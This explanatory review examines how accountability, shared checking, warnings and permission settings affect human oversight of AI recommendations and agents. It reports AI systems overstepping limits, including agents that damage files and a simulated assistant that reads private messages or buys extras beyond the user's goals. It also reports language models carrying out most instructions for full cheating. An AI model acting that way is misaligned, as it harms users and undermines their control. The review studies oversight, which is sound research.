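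Caution does not seem to explain the algorithm's advantage. The advice was always lower than people's own estimates, and a low figure is safer to give to a lender. But caution should have made people follow the human adviser's low estimate more closely too. Without an accuracy rate, the weight given to the human's advice was 0.58 for the loan application, and the averages for the other group imply that it was about 0.57 for people deciding whether to sell.

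The experiment is only indirect evidence about accountability. The researchers did not vary whether participants gave their names, and the loan application was imaginary, so no lender would read it. Concern about justifying using the advice rose only from 3.44 to 3.82 on a seven-point scale. Selling a house and applying for a loan also differ in ways other than who will examine the figure.

### Less reliance and better reliance

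The house experiment also cannot show whether accountable people relied on the algorithm well, because the weight of advice measures only how far participants moved toward the advice. The advice was always 6% below the participant's own estimate, so following it could make the estimate more or less accurate, depending on whether the participant had started too high or too low.

The same problem arises when accountability makes people follow AI less. Suppose the recruiter overrides ten of the software's 100 recommendations at random to make her record look independent. Because six of the 100 are wrong, she will on average fix 0.6 wrong recommendations and reverse 9.4 correct ones.

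Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed experiments that tried to measure "appropriate reliance", meaning people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They found 22 studies that measured this objectively, using measures such as how often people accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice. Interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven of these studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

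These counts do not reflect how large or well designed each study was, and they cover many different interventions. Even so, they make it hard to assume that adding a step to a review process is at least harmless. Nearly all the studies used novices, so they are little help in predicting what an experienced recruiter would do.

Many experiments on AI errors do not measure whether people check the output. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) classifies earlier studies by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. Several measured only reliance. For example, one by Kaate and colleagues recorded whether people adopted an answer that an AI-generated customer persona had made up. A person might reject such an answer after looking for evidence, or because it sounded odd. An employer deciding whether to name reviewers would want to know which, because someone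 who relied on instinct could miss a more convincing error.

### Warnings about errors in generated text

Generative AI gives people documents to check as well as recommendations. The recruiter's software might write a summary of each CV, with one false sentence among twenty true ones. She would have to notice the false sentence first, and she could not correct it by choosing between "invite" and "decline". The results from the dashboard may therefore not apply to checking documents.

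Experiments that hold some participants responsible for checking AI-generated text, and others not, are hard to find, although there may be some. The closest recent studies vary something else about the review. For example, the magazine Success describes an experiment in which 1,261 managers reviewed documents with planted errors. It varied who had supposedly produced the documents, not what the managers were held responsible for.

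There is more evidence on warnings. *Mind Over Machine* (Schneider and Kharlamova, 2025), a pilot study, made ChatGPT's notice about possible mistakes more prominent. People took longer to respond and did more to regulate their own thinking. These results do not show whether they caught more errors.

A more specific kind of warning marks the passages that may be wrong. The consulting firm Accenture and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this in a field experiment with 140 of Accenture's research professionals, according to Fortune (2024). A tool highlighted parts of the AI's text to slow readers down and make them think. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that highlighting only the possible errors did not reliably slow people down compared with a control group, on tasks that typically took one to two hours without AI. The article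 presents this kind of highlighting as a good balance between accuracy and efficiency.

The Accenture experiment is useful evidence because the participants were professionals working with generative AI. But highlighting works only if a tool can identify doubtful passages. If the recruiter comes to rely on the highlights, she may read the rest of the summary less carefully and miss errors the tool did not mark, which would be an omission error. Expecting questions about the whole document could give her a reason to read the unmarked parts, but the experiment did not test highlighting together with that expectation.

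The remedies can also address different causes of overreliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026) separates methods that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves from methods that help them understand how reliable the AI is. Warnings about errors belong to the second category. The paper also notes that people may rely too much on AI to avoid responsibility for a decision. A warning would not remove that motive, but naming the recruiter might, if it convinced her that she would have to answer for the decision anyway.

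### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An employer could also ask the recruiter to make her own decision before seeing the software's recommendation. Researchers call this a "cognitive forcing function", a step that makes someone think analytically instead of accepting the first answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) argued that such steps can reduce overreliance on AI, and later experiments have examined their drawbacks.

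In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of showing people an AI system's answers. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 86 participants each judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's answer on the screen from the start, and 40 in which they answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and could then change their answer.

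People were more accurate with either form of help than without it, but accuracy did not differ reliably between the two forms. The types of mistake did differ, as these shares of all decisions show.

| Result | AI's answer shown from the start | AI's answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Accepted a wrong answer they saw | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI and saw no answer | None | 1.9% |
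| Rejected a correct answer from the AI | 5.6% | 4.0% |

Deciding first more than halved the share of decisions in which people saw a wrong AI answer and accepted it. But when people made the same mistake as the AI on their own, the system showed them nothing, so they had no reason to look again. Counting these cases, they agreed with the AI's mistakes more often than when its answer was on the screen from the start (2.8% against 2.1%). If the recruiter's software showed her nothing whenever she agreed with it, an applicant's forged qualification that both had missed would not get a second look.

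In another of their experiments, with 80 participants, Kokje and colleagues let people choose whether to see the AI's answer. People asked for it in about 27% of cases. Overall accuracy was again no better than when everyone saw the answer automatically. People tended to follow the advice they asked for, whether or not it was right, and when they didn't ask, they missed the benefit of correct advice.

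*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which people estimated whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants who made their own judgement first relied on the AI closer to the right amount overall, but this did not necessarily help them tell when the AI was likely to do better than they were. Similarly, the recruiter could override six recommendations out of 100, which is the right number, but choose the wrong ones.

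*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several ways of prompting people to think about an AI system's plan for a piece of writing and the draft that followed. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors and two did not, so the researchers could count both missed errors and unnecessary corrections. Participants were generally less accurate on the tasks with errors, so they found it easier to approve a sound draft than to notice a faulty one. There were few reliable differences in overreliance between the types of prompt.

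These results do not support ranking warnings, deciding first and accountability, because the studies used different tasks and measured different things, and only Kupfer and colleagues compared accountability directly with one of the alternatives. Warnings have the most direct evidence of increasing verification, while deciding first has better evidence of reducing the number of visible AI errors that people accept. The closest experiment on accountability was too small to settle whether it helps.

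Accountability could also make people less willing to change an early decision. In the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people's thinking became more one-sided when they expected to defend a position they had already stated. If the recruiter has to record her own decision first and expects her manager to see it, she may defend it even when the software is right. In the face-matching experiment, people changed their answer in 44% of disagreements with the AI, but they did not expect to explain to anyone why their first answer had been wrong.

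## Sharing the check with colleagues or with the machine

In the experiments on AI recommendations, each participant checked the output alone. An employer might instead ask two recruiters to check every application. Together they might catch more mistakes, or each might do less because the other is also checking.

### How a shared check weakens

Diffusion of responsibility can lead two people who share a check to each do less of it. Suppose the recruiter learns that a colleague will review the same applications. She now expects him to catch a forged qualification if she misses it, so opening one more CV takes as long as before but seems less likely to change the result. If the employer records only the total number of errors the pair catches, nobody will know which of them skipped a CV, so she opens fewer. Her colleague reasons the same way about her, so each relies on a check that the other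 has cut back.

Psychologists call this drop in effort "social loafing". *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) cites Karau and Williams, who think people work hard on a shared task only as far as they expect their effort to help produce a result they value. Loafing is more likely when others cannot tell who did what, when the partner performs well and when both people do the same work. Naming the recruiter identifies her and makes it clear that she shouldn't count on anyone else. But it could have the opposite effect on an unnamed colleague who shares the check.

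*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) sets out the usual arithmetical argument for a second reviewer. If two reviewers work independently and each catches 70% of errors, both miss the same error only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so together they catch 91%. If each makes less effort and catches only 40%, both miss 36% of errors (0.6 × 0.6) and together they catch 64%, fewer than one reviewer who catches 70%. The pair does worse than that single reviewer only when each catches less than about 45%, so moderate loafing reduces the benefit of a second reviewer but doesn't eliminate it.

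The calculation also assumes that one reviewer's misses are unrelated to the other's. Suppose four errors in ten are obvious and everyone catches them, while each reviewer has an even chance of catching each of the other six. Each reviewer still catches 70% on average, but the pair catches 85% instead of 91%. Two recruiters who read the same misleading summary of a CV will probably miss some of the same errors, even if both are working hard.

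### Pairs watching the same automation

In the NASA-funded experiment that also tested instructions to verify, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. One student in each pair was the pilot, who steered and pressed all the buttons. The other was the co-pilot, who worked through 75 multiplication problems while helping to watch the map and gauges. The experimenters told both students they were responsible for monitoring.

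On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong directives. Crew size made no significant difference to either kind of error, and Skitka does not give separate averages for the two crew sizes. If a student working alone missed about 31% of the unannounced events, two students watching independently would both miss the same event about 10% of the time, or about 0.6 events out of six. An experiment of this size would probably have detected such a large improvement, so the co-pilots do not seem to have worked as an independent check.

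This could be diffusion of responsibility, but the co-pilots were also busy with arithmetic and had to alert the pilot before the event passed. Cymek and colleagues point out that Skitka did not measure how much each student monitored the instruments.

They recorded this in their own experiment, in which 36 people worked in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did calculations and changed coolant while an automated system diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. They had to click on two readings to verify a diagnosis, so the researchers could count complete checks. Half the participants believed they were monitoring the system alone. The others believed that a partner at the next workstation was also monitoring it and that only the team's performance would count.

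People working alone checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Together, two partners checked 125 different diagnoses, which was not reliably more than one person working alone. If both had checked as often as people working alone, and had chosen independently which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137. The gap also widened during the 48 minutes, as people working alone checked slightly more over time and people with partners slightly less. Yet the two groups reported similar motivation and feelings of liability, so asking reviewers how responsible they feel may not reveal that they are checking less.

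That experiment measured effort but not errors caught, because the automation never failed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) added failures in two further experiments. Participants who had a partner and expected only a team evaluation made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The two partners' combined results were no better than one person's.

Other participants with partners expected individual feedback on their performance afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, so pairs now did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had also found less loafing when participants expected the researchers to track each partner's monitoring and report it back.

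These experiments are good evidence that making each person's contribution visible can restore effort in a shared check, but they don't show that a name alone would. The feedback also applied to both partners, so the results support recording what each recruiter checked but provide little evidence about making one of them answerable for the work of both.

### Whether the second reviewer sees the first one's answer

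People do not always loaf when they share a check. In Cymek's 2024 experiments, participants searched for the letter E in noisy images that imitated mammograms, which two radiologists often read in turn. A tenth of the 320 images contained an E. Some participants worked alone, and others believed they were doing the first or second of two inspections.

In the first experiment, with 60 participants, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. Both inspectors spent as much time as people working alone, even though they were told that only the team's result would count. Individuals found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 65% expected from two people working independently.

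In the second experiment, with 57 participants, the second inspectors saw marks they believed came from the first inspectors. Cymek had scripted these marks, which were always right for the first three quarters of the session and then stopped appearing. First inspectors spent 8.9 seconds on each image and second inspectors spent 7.0. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which did not differ reliably from either. Once the marks stopped, the second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone (3.05 and 3.21 out of nine), and the pairs again found about twice as many as one person.

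Cymek describes earlier experiments, by Cymek and Manzey, in which loafing was more serious. Participants had several tasks at once, and second inspectors checked much less when they could see a very reliable partner's decisions. They did not slacken when they couldn't see the decisions. In another study, of document checking, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one.

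A second recruiter who sees the first one's decisions may therefore need a reason to keep looking. Hiding those decisions until he has made his own is an easy precaution, and it also stops him from copying a mistake. Despite their advantage, the pairs marked more false targets than individuals did (3.0 against 1.6 per session in the first experiment and 4.3 against 1.6 in the second). They also spent about twice as long on each image in total, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether one person with double the time would have done just as well.

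### The machine as the first reviewer

The software reads every application before the recruiter does, so she already works like a second inspector who can see the first one's answers. The software is also right 94% of the time, and people are more likely to loaf when their partner is reliable. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, uses the term "algorithmic loafing" for following a machine's recommendations without analysing them, as someone might rely on a teammate.

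Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested this with 42 students who searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. One group worked alone. The other believed that a robot had inspected the boards first, and saw its marks. The researchers had staged the inspection and chosen the marks. The robot appeared to find all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the session, then missed five of the last 24.

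Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, and students working alone found 4.2. This result is not very secure, because the test statistic Cymek and colleagues report (Z = −1.83) would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. The two groups searched about the same area of each board for about the same time, and reported feeling similarly responsible. The researchers suggest that students working with the robot looked at the boards without fully taking in what they saw.

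If they are right, logs of what the recruiter opened and for how long would not show that she was paying less attention. But there is another explanation that does not involve responsibility. Students working alone found defects throughout the session, while students working after the robot had seen 240 images with nothing left to find. People tend to miss things that rarely appear, and can do so even when they feel fully responsible.

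The robot still helped. If the students left its correct marks in place, they and the robot together found about 98% of the defects over the whole session, compared with about 80% for students working alone.

### Giving the AI a name and a job title

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the experiment on managers mentioned earlier, tested whether people check less when they think of the machine as a colleague. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 857 went on to review documents, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors, which were job descriptions for the human resources managers and budgets for the finance managers.

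The researchers told each manager, at random, that the documents were drafted by an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. All the managers got the same documents. The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of their flags that pointed to real errors. A manager who caught half the errors, and whose flags were right half the time, would score 0.5.

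Across all 813 managers, the story made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Differences appeared among the 23% who had said in the survey that their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. In this table, each figure for the AI employee is the average for the AI tool plus the estimated effect.

| Managers whose organisations list AI agents on charts | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
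|---|---|---|
| Error-catching score (F1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for a further review, when asking could cost them money | 50% | 72% |
| Share of accountability assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Share of accountability assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

The widely repeated figure of 16% comes from the fall in F1 from 0.44 to 0.37. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* calls this a fall in "monitoring intensity", but F1 measures how accurately managers found errors, not how long or how closely they looked. The consulting firm BCG's summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports 18% fewer errors found in a study of more than 1,200 managers and does not mention the subgroup. The F1 scores come from a March 2026 draft marked as preliminary. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*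 reports a version published in July, which may explain why BCG's figure is different.

If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the subgroup, it contained about 187 people, or roughly 60 for each story. Subgroups this small can produce large differences by chance. Wiles and colleagues had a reason to expect the effect in this subgroup, because "AI employee" should mean more to someone whose organisation already uses the idea. They also checked managers' AI use, industry and company size, and found that none of these produced the same pattern. But organisations that put AI on their charts may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure.

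Besides the job title, the stories also differed in how long the AI had been in use. The finance managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, but that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier. Some may have checked ALEX-3's work less because it seemed to have a longer record. This would not explain the whole pattern, since the human Alex had also been there for six months and managers in the subgroup showed no similar drop when reviewing his work.

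The extra requests for review are harder to interpret. Managers who requested a review earned money if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost money if they had caught most of them. Those who asked more often may have realised that their own checking was poor, in which case asking was sensible. In a company, though, the request would pass the document to another reviewer, who might assume that the manager had already read it carefully.

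Wiles and colleagues did not test a scheme that names a responsible person, but their experiment suggests how one could weaken if the AI also seems to own the work. They suggest pairing each AI agent with a person who is ultimately responsible, and setting review standards so that managers review the work themselves instead of asking for another review. Going back to calling the AI a "tool" may not be enough. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a study of AI agents in real organisations, argues that calling them teammates confuses accountability, but also that "tool" does not fit systems that share initiative and judgement with people.

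### Explanations that shift responsibility to the AI

Users can feel that an AI system shares some of the responsibility even when it has no job title. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people online a price classification task with help from an AI. Some also saw an explanation of which features had influenced each recommendation. The study focused on cases where someone was right at first and the AI then gave wrong advice.

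The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer people giving up a correct answer for a wrong one. But they also made people trust the AI's competence more and attribute more responsibility to it, and these changes were associated with more people adopting its mistakes. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects when the AI's advice was right.

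For example, the recruiter's software might give the lack of a driving licence as its reason for declining an applicant. She then knows exactly what to look for in the CV. But the reason also makes the decision look as if someone competent has already considered it and will take responsibility for it.

The researchers chose who saw explanations but only measured how people assigned responsibility, so some other difference between people could explain this link, as it could for the pilots who felt accountable. A stronger test would be to give everyone explanations, tell only half that they would personally have to answer for the decision, and count how many wrong recommendations each half accepted.

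### One named reviewer or several

An employer could respond to diffusion of responsibility by removing the second recruiter and naming the first. How much this would lose depends on how much the pair was loafing. In the 2018 experiments, two people who expected only a team evaluation found no more failures than one person, so the employer would halve the labour and miss little. In the 2024 experiments, pairs found far more targets than one person did. To make up the difference, naming the lone inspectors would have had to raise the share of targets they found from 40% to 71%, which is implausible.

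A second independent check also lets the employer estimate how many errors nobody caught, which it can't do with only one reviewer. Suppose two recruiters separately check 1,000 recommendations. Each finds 42 errors, and 29 of these are the same. The second recruiter found 29 of the first one's 42, which suggests that he catches about 69% of all errors. If his 42 are about 69% of the total, there are probably about 61 errors. Together the recruiters found 55, so they probably both missed about six. The true number is higher if some errors are hard for everyone to see.

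However, adding reviewers can make the final decisions worse if any one of them can reject a recommendation. Suppose a recruiter reviews the software that is wrong six times in 100. She catches 70% of its errors but wrongly rejects 2% of its good recommendations, so final accuracy is about 96.3%. If a second, equally good recruiter works independently and either can override the software, they catch more errors but wrongly reject nearly 4% of the good recommendations, and accuracy falls to about 95.7%. They could avoid this by rereading the CV together whenever they disagree.

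Naming one recruiter and keeping the other as an unnamed backup gives the backup less to gain from careful work, as in the theory about audit partners. None of these experiments named only one of two reviewers, so the size of this effect is unknown. The feedback experiments suggest recording each recruiter's check separately, even if only one makes the final decision.

If two full reviews cost too much, a colleague could review a random 20 of every 100 applications without seeing the software's recommendation or the recruiter's decision. With six errors in 100, each sample would contain only about one, so the employer would need results from many batches to judge how many errors the recruiter misses. The recruiter would not know which applications her colleague would check, so she could not safely leave any to him.

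## How much people let an AI system do when they must answer for it

Rechecking a sample can uncover mistakes in decisions the recruiter has already reviewed. Before she reviews anything, she or her employer has to decide what the software may read and do on its own and when it must stop and ask.

She can open the CV when she checks a recommendation, but when she decides what the software may do by itself, the applications have not arrived yet, and she may never see how it handles them. If she lets it decline the bottom fifty applicants by itself, checking the others carefully will not help a good applicant among those fifty. She could therefore catch more errors in the outputs she sees while letting more errors through overall.

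### Two opposite predictions

Having to answer for the software could make the recruiter let it decide less on its own. If it rejects a qualified applicant without her involvement, she will have to explain why she allowed that, and she can avoid this by requiring her approval for every applicant. But she could also let it decide more, because approving a bad recommendation would call her own judgement into question, and she may hope that people will blame the software for decisions she had no part in.

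Research on delegating to other people favours the first prediction. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'* describes studies by Mary Steffel and colleagues in which people avoided delegating a choice if they would still be officially responsible for the result. People also avoided delegating to junior colleagues, regardless of who was officially responsible, because they expected to be blamed themselves. A named recruiter stays officially responsible, and the software is more like a junior colleague than a boss.

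However, people who delegate do sometimes escape blame. In *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, participants blamed a legislature less when it delegated a decision to a government agency than when it acted directly, even if the agency had no power to change the outcome. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy looked for a similar effect in survey experiments about judges who used algorithms, and found no support for the shifts in blame they had expected. These experiments measured how observers assign blame, but the recruiter will act on what she expects her manager to think, and her expectation may be wrong.

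### Vague instructions and dishonest results

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of honesty to study what people ask a machine to do for them. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number reported, so reporting a 2 as a 6 earned four extra cents.

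In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Depending on their group, those using a machine wrote a rule telling it what to report for each number, chose one of three sets of example reports to train it, or turned a dial with seven settings between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second experiment, with 801 people, let those in the three machine groups choose whether to delegate, and its figures for those groups cover only those who delegated.

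| Method | Chose honesty | 95% interval, first experiment | 95% interval, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Wrote explicit rules | About 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Chose training examples | About 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Set a goal on the dial | 12–16% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Someone who cheats with explicit rules has to write "if the roll is 2, report 6", while someone who turns the dial towards profit never has to state the lie and can tell themselves that the machine chose it. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes cheating feel less wrong. Their first experiment assigned the methods at random, so it is good evidence that the form of an instruction changes what people ask for, and a weaker sense of responsibility is a plausible reason.

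But the researchers did not confirm that reason directly. They asked people afterwards about guilt and how responsible they felt, but could not clearly interpret their measures of moral emotions. The dial also exaggerates the contrast. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who picked a setting at random would have scored about 14%. Vagueness cannot explain the whole decline, because honesty fell from 95% to 75% even when people had to write out every rule, a drop the researchers had not expected.

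In the second experiment, about half of the participants delegated, whichever method they were given. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate with the dial or the training examples, which made the machine easier to blame. The result is some evidence against the idea that people delegate more when they can shift blame, but participants could earn at most 60 cents, so they had little blame to avoid.

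Later experiments used written instructions, which are closer to how people use current AI systems. About a quarter of the instructions for the die-roll task asked for some dishonesty, about the same as with explicit rules, and people did not reliably ask for more of it from a chatbot than from a human. Across this task and one about tax, humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of instructions for full cheating, while older language models such as GPT-4o carried out about 60% to 95%. The recruiter therefore cannot count on software to refuse an improper request the way a junior colleague might.

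None of these experiments tested named accountability, because Köbis and colleagues did not vary whether participants gave their names or expected to explain their instructions. They also measured how honest a request was, not how many tasks people let the machine handle. The results are still relevant to what a named person should have to record. If the recruiter tells the software to "reduce early resignations", it may decline parents of young children, something she might never have written as a rule. Even with her name on that goal, she could say she never intended that result. An employer could make this harder to claim by requiring her to write down which applicants the software may decline and why.

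### What people permit in practice

The best data on how much people let an AI system do come from the use of AI agents, which can take actions such as running commands, changing files and sending messages. Programmers were among the first to use them widely. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user to approve each action by default, but users could write standing rules or turn off the approval requests.

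Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

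The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed instead that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both readings fit the numbers, since 9% is nearly double 5% but still leaves 91% of turns uninterrupted. The number of interruptions is a poor measure of how many errors users caught, because the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. The figures also don't prove that experience makes people more permissive, because those who dislike giving an agent freedom may stop using it before their 750th session.

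Later figures from the same company suggest that users approve many actions with little thought. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to take an action but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Users may think harder about a plan because it shows the agent's overall approach, although rejecting a plan may also be a convenient way to ask for changes. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

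The company also hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was using these results to justify replacing manual approval with that check, so independent researchers should repeat the experiment. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a person who had to answer for the damage might have read the requests more carefully.

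Programmers appear more cautious when they describe their own limits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Almost all (98%) were more willing to grant an agent access if it could only read files, and 81% if the access had clear boundaries. Most would never let an agent see sensitive data (62%) or give it administrator rights over the computer (56%). But 34% admitted that they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of being faster.

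In that survey, about 31% of respondents said they were more careful with permissions at work than on personal projects. Accountability may be one reason, since someone at work may ask them to explain a mistake. But a mistake may also do more damage at work, and the survey results don't distinguish between the two reasons.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and linked 80 of them to users who had turned on automatic approval. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the request for approval did not make clear what the command would do. Like the database of invented court cases, these reports cover only failures, so they cannot show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

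### Rules that postpone the decision

Writing the rules in advance does not necessarily settle what an AI system may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people with no software background to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the user's goals, such as booking a ride to the airport, and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

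One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they mostly postponed the decision.

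They then approved most of what the assistant asked for. The group with rules blocked about 40% of the unnecessary actions, compared with about 60% for the group that judged every action. Of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead under the rules, people had approved 133 when asked. Yan added some participants to the rules group later without random assignment, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. Nobody in the study had to answer for the assistant's actions.

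"Ask" is attractive to someone who expects to be questioned. The recruiter could show her manager a setting that requires her approval for every rejection, and it would look responsible even if she approved all of them. Yan's participants had no such reason to choose "ask" but still chose it 81% of the time, so accountability might have little room to increase that share. It could still change what people do when the system asks for their approval.

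### Choosing what is easiest to justify

Psychologists call a choice defensive when someone believes one option is best for the organisation but picks another to protect themselves. For *C. Y. A.* (2018), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. On average, the managers said 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Four in five reported at least one such decision, and 17% reported that at least half were partly defensive.

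Artinger and colleagues identify a team's reaction to failure as a major cause. Some teams look for someone to blame, while others look for what went wrong to prevent it from happening again. Managers reported both the decisions and their team's attitude in one survey, so the survey cannot establish which caused which. The survey may also understate the problem, because senior managers had to forward the invitation to their subordinates, and those who expected embarrassing answers might not have done so.

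Defensive decisions are not always cautious. Artinger and colleagues give the example of a manager who buys an investment she thinks is overpriced because everyone else is buying it. If it fails, others will have made the same mistake. The recruiter might likewise let her software decline applicants automatically because competing firms do, even if she thinks this gives it too much freedom. If her firm's policy is that a person approves everything, it is safer for her to let the software do less. Accountability might therefore push people towards whatever scope seems normal around them, which could mean more freedom for the AI in some firms and less in others. This would fit with the house-valuation experiment, where people relied more on an algorithm when they expected a lender to see the figure.

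Most research on the cautious kind has been about public officials. The Italian paper *Burocrazia difensiva* (2021) adopts a definition of defensive bureaucracy as decisions that are needlessly late and overly cautious. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis looked for signs of it in the insurance that Italian officials can buy against personal liability, and in whether the timing of public-works tenders varied with the activity of the national audit court. The recruiter's employer could similarly look for delay and excessive caution in the software's logs.

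### Recognising too much caution

Suppose the software makes recommendations on 1,000 applications and, as before, 6% of them are wrong. At first the recruiter lets it decide 700 applications alone and refer to her the 300 it flags as difficult. After her employer names her as the person responsible for the system, she lets it decide only 300 and refer the other 700.

| Result | Broad scope | Narrow scope |
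|---|---|---|
| Settled without asking | 700 | 300 |
| Wrong decisions among these | 12 | 3 |
| Referred to the recruiter | 300 | 700 |
| Wrong recommendations among these | 48 | 57 |

Nearly one in six of the original 300 referrals involved a wrong recommendation, compared with only nine of the 400 extra referrals, or about one in 44. Needless escalation would produce this pattern, in which referrals rise but the added ones almost never need correcting. A single sound recommendation doesn't prove that a referral was needless, because the recruiter couldn't have known in advance that it was sound. The employer has to look at the error rate for that type of application.

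The narrow scope can still be worthwhile. If the recruiter catches 70% of the wrong recommendations she reviews, about 26 errors get through with the broad scope and 20 with the narrow one. But if the longer queue tires her and she catches only half, about 32 get through with the narrow scope, more than with the broad one. This is a realistic danger, since Anthropic's testers became much worse at refusing dangerous commands as the requests added up.

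Over-restriction is different because it stops the software from doing something useful. If the recruiter forbids it to open attached certificates, it cannot find a missing licence, and unless somebody checks by hand, nobody will. In her logs, permitted work would then fall and manual work would rise, but people would reach the same answers the software would have given. Yan measured one form of over-restriction directly, using the share of necessary actions that went ahead. Participants who approved each action completed 94% of them, so they blocked few useful actions.

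Anthropic's 97% approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless and the agent should have asked less, or that users were approving harmful ones without reading them. The rate alone isn't enough to tell which, so someone has to independently judge a random sample of the requests, along with some of the actions the agent took without asking.

### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have tested whether naming a person as answerable for an AI system changes how much they let it do. The studies by Steffel and colleagues come closest. They varied who was officially responsible, but participants delegated to other people rather than to AI systems. The usage data record what users permit, but not who would have to answer for the result.

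Researchers could test this directly by giving working recruiters the same screening software and randomly assigning them to four groups. Half the recruiters would have their names attached to their software settings, and the other half would have an untraceable code. Within each half, some would expect to justify their settings to an auditor and the rest would expect no questions. The recruiters with codes could explain their settings in writing, as the anonymous students did in the essay experiment, but the researchers would have to check that named and anonymous recruiters took the audit equally seriously.

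Each recruiter would choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for several kinds of application, data and action before seeing any results. They would also choose between writing explicit rules and setting a general goal. They would then use the software for several weeks and could change the settings at any time. The researchers would plant wrong recommendations throughout so they could count the errors in decisions the software made alone and the errors that recruiters caught in the cases referred to them. They would also count the referrals of types that rarely go wrong and the useful work that the settings prevented.

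If naming makes people limit their own risk, the named recruiters should choose "allow" less often. If they are trying to shift blame, they should choose it more often and prefer goals to explicit rules. If they choose "ask" more often without catching more errors, that would suggest they wanted a setting that was easy to defend.

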